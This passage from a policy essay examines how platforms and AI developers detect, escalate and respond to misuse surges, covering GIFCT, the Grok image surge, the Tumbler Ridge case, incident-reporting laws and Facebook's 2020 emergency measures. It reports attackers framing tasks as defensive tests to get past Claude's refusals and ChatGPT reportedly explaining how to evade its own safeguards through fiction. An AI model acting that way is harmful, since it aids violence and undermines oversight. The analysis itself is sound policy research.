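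GIFCT could settle much of this by publishing the cases it considered but turned down. A GIFCT working group (GIFCT, 2023) suggested that companies measure how long they take to activate the framework, but the log gives only the date of each activation, not the time of day, and doesn't show when GIFCT first heard of the event. The log also lists five activations for 2024, while GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) gives seven.

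The results of past activations also varied widely. GIFCT activated after a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 and after a livestreamed shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023. Members added almost 120,000 hashes for the attackers' material after the first and three after the second. Nobody could have known on the day which footage would spread in so many versions. The Louisville activation could look like a false alarm in hindsight, but a quick response may have been one reason so few versions appeared.

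### Rare crises and false alarms

Suppose a company's monitoring picks out 1,000 events in a year that might be the start of a crisis, and ten of them are. The company has a good detector, which flags 90% of the real crises and only 2% of the other events. It will flag nine real crises and raise about 20 false alarms (2% of 990), so only about 31% of its alarms will be real.

The base-rate problem is that when crises are rare, even a small error rate across many harmless events produces more false alarms than real ones. Staff who haven't done the calculation may conclude that the detector is broken, and after a run of false alarms may stop taking it seriously. GIFCT has an easier task because it begins with violence that has already happened. A developer that searches millions of conversations for the start of a surge has a much lower base rate.

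A company can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second signal. If the second detector is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag about eight of the ten real crises and, on average, fewer than one of the harmless events. Nearly every alarm is then real, but the company misses two crises instead of one and responds later to the rest. In practice, signals are also seldom independent. A news story about a new trick can lead to more user reports, searches and harmless attempts by curious users on the same afternoon.

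The odds also change with the situation. In the weeks after a risky new feature appears, perhaps 100 of 1,000 such events would be real. The same detector would then produce 90 true alarms and 18 false ones, so staff could trust its alarms much more. When requests to undress people rose sharply in the week after X launched image editing with Grok, xAI's staff had good reason to treat even weak evidence as serious.

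### When activation pays

A 31% chance of a real crisis may be more than enough to justify activation, depending on what activation costs and how much harm it prevents. Let *p* be the probability that the crisis is real, *C* the cost of the emergency response, and *H* the harm that the response would avert if the crisis is real. The company pays *C* in either case, which also makes it the cost of a false alarm. On average, activation averts *p* × *H*, so it is worth doing when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*:

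*p* > *C* / *H*

If a response imposes a burden equal to 1 unit of harm and would avert 20 units in a real crisis, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real crisis is above 5%. An alarm that is right 31% of the time is enough to justify it. If the burden is 10 units, the threshold rises to 50% and the same alarm is not enough.

*H* is the harm that the response can still avert, which is usually less than the total harm. As the UK riots went on, Meta became more certain but could prevent less harm. By 6 August, *p* was close to 1, but most of the benefit of responding was gone. *H* was also small for the Haifa video, because activation had not changed how Meta's software treated the video.

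The rule also shows why a single trigger for the whole protocol is clumsy. A company can take the less burdensome steps on weak evidence and save the more burdensome ones until it knows more. The figures below are invented, and each row counts only the burden and benefit that a step adds to the steps above it.

| Step | Added cost | Added harm averted if the crisis is real | Worth taking if *p* is above |
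|---|---|---|---|
| Call in staff to investigate | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Limit a feature for new accounts | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Switch the feature off for everyone | 300 | 500 | 60% |

After the 31% alarm, the company should call in staff and limit new accounts but leave the feature on for everyone else. If the investigation finds a common cause and raises the probability to 80%, the company should switch the feature off. If the investigation points to a harmless explanation, staff can lift the limit after a few hours.

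GIFCT's many advisories don't necessarily show carelessness. The bar for issuing a notice that asks members to pay attention should be low because it requires little work from them, while a request for dozens of companies to hash and search for a video requires more.

Ofcom rejected formal tiers for its own measures, arguing that they would add complexity, delay activation and burden small providers, which would have to monitor several categories of incident. These objections are fair when staff must agree on the level of a crisis before they do anything. They are weaker if the first step is nearly automatic and staff decide on each later step separately.

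The rule can lead managers to wait too long even if they calculate correctly. A false alarm costs the company revenue and annoys its customers, while most of the harm from a missed crisis falls on other people. If the company counts only its own losses, it will underestimate *H* and set the threshold for action too high. This is an argument for sufficient triggers at the cheaper steps, because the company chooses them before a crisis, when it doesn't yet know which popular feature will be at stake.

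### What an AI developer can measure

A developer that runs its own model has four main sources of evidence.

The developer can count how often its classifiers flag a request or an answer as dangerous, but the total can hide a sudden rise in misuse. Suppose people send ten million requests a day, 100 of them belong to a dangerous activity, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags one harmless request in a thousand. It will flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the dangerous activity doubles overnight, the classifier will flag about 90 more requests, which raises the total by less than 1%. The number of false flags varies by about 100 from day to day by chance, so nobody watching the total would notice the increase.

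**Repeated request patterns.** The same doubling is easy to see if the developer groups similar requests. Ninety extra requests that follow one template, or use the same trick to get past the model's refusals, form a group that barely existed the day before. Hashes can't group them, so the developer has to compare the meaning or structure of the messages. Requests are harder to group when users write each one afresh or have another model do it.

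**New accounts.** Hundreds of accounts that appear within hours, share payment details or a network address, and make similar requests probably belong to one operator. A rise in new accounts means little by itself, since legitimate growth also causes one. Tracking new accounts also doesn't reveal misuse by the users of an existing business customer.

Police, researchers, victims and other developers can report harm that the developer never sees, including misuse that its classifiers miss. When people run open-weight models on their own machines, these reports are nearly the only signal the developer has. They are often slow, but some come early, as the campaign groups' warning about xAI's image tool did.

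A sufficient trigger could combine these sources. For instance, the developer might require on-call staff to investigate whenever a group of similar dangerous requests spreads from 10 accounts to 200 in an hour, or whenever the police and another developer report the same method on the same day. The developer would have to set these thresholds from its own records and test them on past incidents, counting the false alarms each would have caused.

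In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent individually, and told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive tests. A classifier that judged each request separately could easily have passed them. But the attackers also sent thousands of requests, often several a second, which is faster than any human user could. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, closing accounts as it found them.

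OpenAI publishes similar cases and reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. These accounts help other developers recognise methods of misuse. They don't give the usual level of misuse or the increase that would make staff declare an emergency. An outsider would need both numbers to judge whether a company had responded in time.

British regulation will not set those numbers for most chatbots. Ofcom's crisis measures apply to services where users can encounter one another's content, and they still had to go through Parliament when Ofcom published them in June 2026. Ofcom says some generative AI services may work this way, and those services would have to consider the measures if they also meet the other criteria. The measures exclude fraud and child sexual abuse, which Ofcom says are persistent online and need routine, long-term action. But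 a persistent harm can also surge, as fake sexual images did on X.

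## Escalation: who decides and who is told

Suppose a reviewer at an AI company reads a conversation in which a user describes shooting people at a school. The reviewer can pass it to a manager with the power to close accounts or restrict the service. The company can report the user to the police. It can also tell a regulator if many people are exploiting the same fault in the model.

Escalation can mean several things, including reporting to the police and reporting to a regulator, and each needs different evidence and has a different deadline. The police need to know about a person who may hurt someone, while a regulator needs to know about an event and may not need any user's name. A company might refer twenty users to the police without telling anyone that its safeguards have stopped working.

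### Inside the company

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with Californian and European law, summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan in about a page. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets and report forms, regulators, journalists, or OpenAI's own review of activity on and off its services. Staff then decide whether the event is a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. Longer-term repairs follow the investigation. OpenAI also checks whether the law requires it to report the incident, and holds a retrospective "if needed".

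This is a sensible order of work, and the list of channels rightly includes the press and outside activity, which matter when the harm happens somewhere the developer can't see. But OpenAI doesn't say who may declare an incident or switch off a feature, though it lists seven officers and groups, from the general counsel to the head of preparedness, who may propose changes to the framework. The summary also has no time limit for triage and no list of restrictions that staff may impose. OpenAI does promise incident response at all hours, but the promise is in its chapter on security, which is about protecting the company's own systems and data.

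The full plan may well cover all of this. A company also has reason to keep private some details that attackers could use, but it could publish the job title of the person in charge and the maximum time for a first decision without helping them much.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains a more demanding checklist. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked whether they had a written emergency plan with a threshold for using it, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster. It also asked whether they had tested restoring an older model worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they had held a live drill in the past year.

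Other developers' published policies have different gaps. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised internal procedures for severe jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its refusals. These procedures would include restricting access in an emergency, and Anthropic would rehearse them in exercises. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was mostly about what a model can do. Google aimed to inform governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. A sudden change in how people use an existing model would not necessarily trigger that notice.

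xAI was the most explicit about powers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 it wrote that it might revoke accounts, contact the police, or temporarily shut a system down completely if leaving it on would make a catastrophe materially more likely. Four months later Grok was undressing strangers by the hundred thousand, and X took over two weeks to impose even a partial limit. xAI had reserved the shutdown for catastrophes, and had written only that it "may" use it. Nobody at xAI had to decide anything by a particular hour.

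The default when senior staff can't be reached is probably the most useful thing to fix in advance. A company could let the manager on duty restrict a feature for 12 hours, and require a named executive to extend or lift the restriction before the time runs out. If the executive can't be reached, the duty manager's decision stands. If the feature instead stays on until someone senior agrees to restrict it, any delay leaves it running. Some decisions should go through a slower process, and GIFCT still sends activations for an attacker's own footage to its board. But a company that restricts its own feature for a few hours is asking much less of other people.

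### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. OpenAI says it identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

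Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found that the user had broken the rules, and OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

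The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Retellings of its report differ on who decided against it: Fortune (2026) says the employees did, while The Decoder says management did. The province of British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the review team, which had read the conversations, recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested that claim.

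On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, killed five pupils and an educational assistant, and shot herself. The Government of British Columbia counted 27 people wounded.

After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for catching banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI gave the second account to the police.

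O'Leary's letter is dated 26 February, two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. She wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria over the previous several months, so that it could refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

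OpenAI seems to have changed its criteria before the attack, only months after the June case, when a dozen employees could remember it. In the letter, O'Leary does not mention any recheck of accounts that the company had banned but not referred under the old criteria. Such a review would have taken fairly little work, because reviewers had already narrowed millions of conversations to a small set of worrying ones. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

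Much of the trouble came from requiring that a threat be "imminent". The attack happened almost eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. Imminence is a reasonable test for sending officers to a house that night, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone should look into a teenager who writes about shooting people, particularly when the company is about to close the account it has been using to watch her.

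### Lawsuits and referral figures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Families of the victims have sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims after survivors joined the families. British Columbia filed its own suit in September. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that a Canadian court should hear them because they involve local police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools.

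OpenAI refused to give the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations to the province and asked the court to keep them sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered them released on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

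The magazine Mother Jones had already described some of the contents. It reported that the chatbot explained how to get around its own safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction, and that it praised a 3D-printed ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made. If those reports are accurate, both OpenAI's model and its referral process failed, and a call to the RCMP would have addressed only the second failure. The company would also have needed to find out whether the same fictional framing worked for other users.

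OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, a little over two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not publish the figure for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to an arrest. It wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support.

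One of those stories is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so his case can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a good deal, because they may show that he and the chatbot were writing a story, or that the chatbot was encouraging him.

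OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. To judge its threshold for referring people to the police, an outsider would need to know how many referrals the police considered worth pursuing, and how many of the people OpenAI reviewed but did not refer later hurt someone. OpenAI has not committed to publishing either number.

### How low should the threshold be?

The main argument for a lower reporting threshold is that a company sees only what a user types, while the police may have other evidence. They may know that the same person has threatened a neighbour, or that there are guns in the house, and several weak pieces of evidence can be alarming together. If the company waits until the conversation alone is conclusive, the police never get the chance to combine that evidence. A ban makes this worse, since the user may move to another account or another company's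 model, and the developer that knew most about the danger stops receiving information.

The harms are also very unequal, since an unnecessary inquiry may frighten and humiliate somebody, but a missed attack can kill eight people. British Columbia argues in its suit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is possible, but nobody knows what the police would have done in June with a report of violent writing that named no target. They might have opened a file and taken no further action.

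A lower threshold for contacting the police could discourage people from telling chatbots things they would tell almost nobody else. People write violent fiction with chatbots, describe intrusive thoughts and say what they would like to do to a former boss. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its staff might pass threatening conversations to the police. Some of that anger was about surveillance in general. But a person who is frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop discussing them if he expects to be reported, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can direct him to help.

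A police visit can be dangerous. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch at his front door after a hoax caller reported a hostage-taking. An AI company's report is better evidence than an anonymous call, but officers who expect an armed attacker may still react the same way. The risk is greater for someone in a mental health crisis, and greater still in countries where police abuse detainees. OpenAI already treats suicidal users differently for similar reasons. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs them to professional support and the company does not call the police.

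Some invented figures show how quickly false reports accumulate. Suppose reviewers send 1,000 users for detailed investigation in three months, ten of whom will attack someone. A strict threshold leads to 50 referrals, including five of the ten, while a looser one leads to 400, including nine.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users referred | 50 | 400 | 350 |
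| Future attackers among them | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Other people reported | 45 | 391 | 346 |

The looser threshold leads to reports on four more attackers and 346 more people who would have hurt nobody. If the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about, the 350 extra referrals prevent two. Whether 175 extra referrals per prevented attack are justified depends almost entirely on what a referral leads to. They are easy to defend if an officer checks some records and perhaps telephones a parent, but very hard to defend if each one sends armed police to somebody's home.

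So the company and the police should agree on more than one kind of referral. An imminent threat would go to emergency officers at once. A worrying case without a date or target would go to a threat-assessment team, with the full conversation and a plain statement of what the company doesn't know. OpenAI also has gentler options. It can notify parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Neither would necessarily have helped in Tumbler Ridge, where one of the victims was the attacker's mother.

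With a separate route for less urgent cases, the argument for a lower threshold is stronger than the argument against it, as long as trained people have read the conversation first. A classifier's flag alone should never be enough. OpenAI's current process meets that condition, since software flags a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context, and a small share of cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria and help from mental health experts.

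OpenAI's published standard is still an "imminent and credible risk". This hardly differs from O'Leary's "credible and imminent planning", yet OpenAI says the June account would have a different outcome today. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the wording how strict a company is. They have even less information about Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) wrote in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that within six weeks Anthropic had reported two conversations to the police, one of which allegedly contained threats against its chief executive, and had not published a threshold for either report.

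Escalation decisions are harder during a misuse surge. In the week after a widely reported shooting, many more people than usual talk to chatbots about shootings, and most of them are upset or curious, so any one message is weaker evidence that its writer is dangerous. But some attackers imitate others, so the company can't just raise its threshold for escalation until the coverage fades. It needs more reviewers that week, and the police need to know that referrals may rise.

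### Telling a regulator about an event

No general law requires a developer to report every dangerous user to the police. The newer AI laws cover events, and lawmakers wrote most of them with catastrophes in mind.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

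- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Misuse by ordinary users can qualify mainly through catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

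New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition with a shorter deadline, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The act presumes that models trained with very large amounts of computing power pose this risk. An incident is serious if the model directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines in days.

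| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that it occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
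| | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The European periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Would a surge of small harms count?

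In California it almost certainly would not. If criminals used the same model to write fraudulent messages that cost 100,000 people $300 each, the total loss would be $30 million, about 3% of the $1 billion threshold. It would also come from thousands of separate frauds rather than a single incident. The clause about crimes without human oversight would not apply, because people directed the model. Even losses of $1.2 billion across 4 million victims would probably not qualify, because the frauds would still be separate and directed by people.

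The Tumbler Ridge attack also falls short. Its eight deaths and 27 injuries total 35 people, below the threshold of more than 50, and a conversation about guns is not expert help with a weapon of mass destruction. The law's 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so a user who is about to kill somebody does not trigger it by that fact alone.

Europe's rules come closer to requiring a report. A company might have to report within ten days if its chatbot indirectly contributed to a single death. Sexualised images of real people might also qualify, because they may breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and may seriously harm a victim's mental health. But the harm from each image has to be serious enough on its own, and the Code sets no number of lesser harms that would together amount to a serious incident. A company can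 combine similar incidents in one report only if each already counts as serious.

The Grok images show how much the deadline matters, even if they do qualify. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code, and it must have known about the problem once the Indian government demanded an explanation from X on 2 January 2026. A fifteen-day deadline from that date would have fallen on 17 January, three days after X announced its general block. xAI could therefore have met the deadline and still told the AI Office about the surge only after the worst of it was over. It is also unclear whether the duty applied, because a company may use a separate image generator that is too small to count as a systemic risk.

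These laws make sure that governments hear about disasters and near-disasters, which is mostly what their drafters wanted. They work poorly for alerting governments to fast, widespread misuse, because each law bases reporting on how serious an incident is, and a surge can consist of a million events that are individually minor.

### Earlier notice, at home and abroad

A shorter deadline would help only if companies could report before they understood what had happened. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, organisations such as hospitals and energy companies already report in stages. They send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. The early warning can be a few lines long. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about a similar 24-hour communication protocol for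 particular dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, with points of contact agreed in advance.

A government could tie the 24-hour notice for a misuse surge to the company's own decision to activate its crisis protocol, so nobody would have to prove that the harm had passed a legal threshold. The company would report what it had seen, what it had restricted and when it expected to know more. But a company could avoid the notice by not activating its protocol, and xAI might have done that in January. Regulators could reduce the temptation by keeping early notices confidential and not treating them as admissions of fault. They could also add a second trigger that the company doesn't control, such as a set number of public complaints.

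Misuse of a popular model also spreads across borders within hours. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that governments decide in advance which risks they will accept, which emergency powers they will use if those risks are exceeded and what evidence they will share. If an incident may have a foreign connection, officials would contact the other country through an existing technical channel before blaming anyone in public. They would need a specific reason to keep information secret, and someone would review that reason later. This advice is sound for a suspected attack by a foreign state, because a public accusation is hard to withdraw, but it is less useful when the users are spread across many countries and nobody suspects a government.

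Researchers have also drafted criteria for deciding when other countries need to be involved. In one scheme, officials first check whether an incident is in scope and whether it is an immediate threat. An immediate threat would go straight to international mobilisation. Otherwise, officials consider how severe the harm already is, then whether it is likely to spread across borders, and finally whether it could be irreversible. They then decide whether to mobilise other countries, send an alert that offers information or support, or take no international action.

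The Grok surge would probably have qualified for an alert under such a scheme. Though smaller in scale than a pandemic, it had crossed borders, and a woman can't take back a picture once strangers have copied it. An alert in the first days of January could have given regulators in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Britain and the EU the same facts at the same time. Instead, each wrote to X, blocked Grok or opened an investigation on its own schedule.

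## Emergency measures on platforms and in AI services

A company that has warned the police and the regulators still has to deal with the misuse on its own service. Emergency measures differ mainly in what they act on:

- Content: the company removes a video or withholds an answer that a model has written.
- Reach: a post stays up, but fewer people see it.
- Features: staff switch off a function such as live broadcasting or image editing.
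- Accounts: the company limits or closes the accounts of particular users.
- The whole service: nobody can use it.

Measures further down this list usually affect more innocent users, but a crude content filter can affect more of them than removing a rarely used feature. Reach has no exact equivalent in a private chat with an AI model, because only one person sees each answer. The nearest equivalent is the quantity of output, which a developer can limit for each account.

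### Facebook's measures around the 2020 election

Facebook's best-known emergency measures date from the US presidential election of 3 November 2020. Staff called them "break-glass" measures, after the fire alarms behind a pane of glass, and the company used 63 of them. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack, gives dates for a dozen. These are eight of them:

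| Measure | Acts on | Started in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | Reach | 4 October |
| Slow the spread of links to new or unknown websites | Reach | 9 October |
| Stop recommending political groups | Reach | 20 October |
| Lower posts in proportion to the chance that they break the rules | Reach | 20 October |
| Freeze comments on posts in groups with a lot of hate speech or incitement | Features | by 23 October |
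| Lower posts that contain keywords about voter fraud | Reach | 5 November |
| Lower posts by users who have repeatedly shared false stories | Accounts and reach | 5 November |
| Lower unreliable news sources and raise reliable ones | Reach | 7 November |

Most of these measures limit how widely posts spread. People could still write that the election had been stolen, but Facebook's software ranked those posts lower in other people's feeds. Mistakes do less harm this way, because a harmless post ranked lower by accident is still there for anyone who looks for it.

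The proportional rule also let Facebook act on weak evidence. If a classifier gave a post a 5% chance of breaking the rules, the software lowered the post by 5%. A company that only removes posts has to wait until it is fairly sure, and until then a doubtful post spreads freely. Facebook phased the rule in for hate speech, from 25% on 20 October to 100% on 28 October, which gave staff a week to notice problems.

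After the vote, violent posts and incitement rose by as much as 45% by some counts, and Facebook added more measures. The measure on news sources was well targeted, since up to 70% of the material from Facebook pages that cast doubt on the election came from publishers with low quality scores.

On 5 November Facebook also deleted the first "Stop the Steal" group, which had gained 361,292 members in less than 23 hours. But 321 such groups appeared between election day and the end of the month, and Facebook acted against only 43. Deleting one group did nothing about its organisers or the people who wanted to join it. A daily limit on invitations suited the problem better, because 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations to these groups. Committee staff thought the limit may have slowed the organisers at first.

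The measures affected many ordinary posts too. Facebook called them "blunt instruments designed to deal with specific crisis scenarios" in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a note to employees from autumn 2021. For example, it had limited the audience for live videos that its software predicted might be about the election, including reasonable videos and some unrelated to the election. Facebook kept a few measures permanently but withdrew many in December 2020, before the attack on the Capitol.

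### What changed in people's feeds

The public doesn't know the exact timing or effect of most of the 63 measures, so researchers have had to infer these from what people saw. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used data from Meta on how often people viewed links to news articles. The study included links shared at least 100 times, from more than a thousand sources. It counted a source as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades the accuracy of news outlets, rated it "mixed" or worse.

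From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year-long study period. This is a relative fall, so if ten in every 100 news views went to such sources in the rest of the period, between seven and eight did during these months.

Bagchi and colleagues had no control group, so something else that winter may have caused part of the fall. According to the committee's staff, the measure on news sources ended on 10 December, returned on 13 January and ended again on 16 February. It was therefore off for about eight of the 18 weeks, though some other measures stayed on. Either its effect was larger than 24% while it was active, or something else was also keeping untrustworthy news down. But false stories about the election may well have increased after the vote, in which case the measures achieved more than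 the figure suggests. The result was similar when the researchers used ratings from another company, NewsGuard.

Their analysis was a response to an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, which *Science* published in 2023. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of Facebook users saw the newest posts first, while the others kept Facebook's usual feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, which seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protects people from bad information. But for much of the experiment, the usual feed included the emergency measures.

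A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the feed sorted by time, the usual feed had about 59. If the emergency measures had reduced the usual feed's count by 24%, it would have had about 78 without them (59 divided by 0.76), and the gap between the two feeds would have been 22% rather than 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

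*Science* responded to the criticism with an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. In its defence, Facebook had told employees in 2021 that it spoke publicly about the measures, and Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. But researchers need to know which measures were on in which week. The experiment was part of a joint project between Meta and outside academics, who asked Meta for more details about the measures for a later study in the project and did not get them.

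That later study was *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024), by González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, including Guess. It followed the roughly 1 billion posts that American adults reshared on Facebook between July 2020 and the start of February 2021. For posts with at least 100 shares, it compared periods when Facebook had many emergency measures in force with periods when it had few. It counted posts as false if outside fact-checkers had rated them false.

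| Period | Emergency measures | Average shares per false post | Per political post | Per post of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 9 October | Few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 10 December to 1 January | Few | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| From 1 January | Many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

False posts spread 36% less in the second period than in the first, while political posts spread only 8% less. This is roughly what we would expect if the measures reduced the spread of false posts more than that of political posts in general. But when Facebook eased the measures in December, false posts recovered only to 572 shares. The number of widely shared false posts had also been falling since July, well before most of the measures began, and González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook made other important changes it never documented. They also cite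 earlier research that found little effect from the measure on news sources. Part of that research tracked five prominent outlets, so it would miss a change among hundreds of small ones.

The measures probably reduced the spread of false news, perhaps by about a quarter, but nobody outside Meta can tell which ones worked. A company could test a measure fairly easily by introducing it for a random half of its users a day before the rest. The delay would be hard to justify for a measure that protects people from violence, but much easier for one that staff already doubt.

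### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker on a social network slows the spread of a fast-rising post before anyone has established whether it is false, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading when prices fall too quickly. Facebook introduced one in 2020 that limits how widely its software spreads a post without removing it, according to *Social media for public health*, a review article. During the election, the breaker applied to links to unfamiliar websites. On 23 October, Facebook cut the threshold to a quarter of its original level, so that a smaller rise would trigger the breaker.

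Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated what such measures could achieve. They began with tweets about 430 misleading stories from the 2020 election and picked out 454 bursts, totaling 10.5 million posts, in which a story suddenly took off. They adapted a model of diseases that spread through a few very infectious people. In their version, a post by someone with many followers leads to more new posts, and interest fades as the audience gets used to the story. After fitting the model to the real bursts, they reran it with different interventions.

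| Simulated intervention | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts about the story after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove all posts about the story after 4 hours | 56% |
| Make the story 10% less viral after 4 hours | 45% |
| Persuade people to share 10% less | 26% |
| Ban verified accounts that spread three misleading stories | 13% |
| Combine several mild measures | 53% |

After four hours, 44% of the posts have already appeared, so a measure that starts then can prevent at most 56%. The circuit breaker prevents four-fifths of these remaining posts, even though it reduces the number of new posts that each post leads to by only 10%. This reduction compounds with each round of sharing, so the tenth round is only 35% of the size it would otherwise have been (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times).

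The results for removal and for the breaker assume that the platform catches every story. If it caught a fifth of them, and these were of typical size, removal after 30 minutes would prevent only about 19% of posts. The combined package is more realistic because it slows just 5% of the content, but nearly all of the 53% must then come from the prompts to share less and the account bans rather than the breaker. It is unclear whether a real platform could make a story 10% less viral just by not recommending it.

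The benefit of limiting misuse compounds in an AI service only if misuse leads to more misuse. On X, people saw pictures that Grok had altered and asked for their own, so an early limit would probably have prevented later requests as well. Someone who uses a private chatbot to write fraudulent emails doesn't recruit other users unless they share their method elsewhere. Blocking 10% of such requests prevents about 10% of the harm, so the developer needs a stronger measure than a platform might.

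### What an AI developer can change

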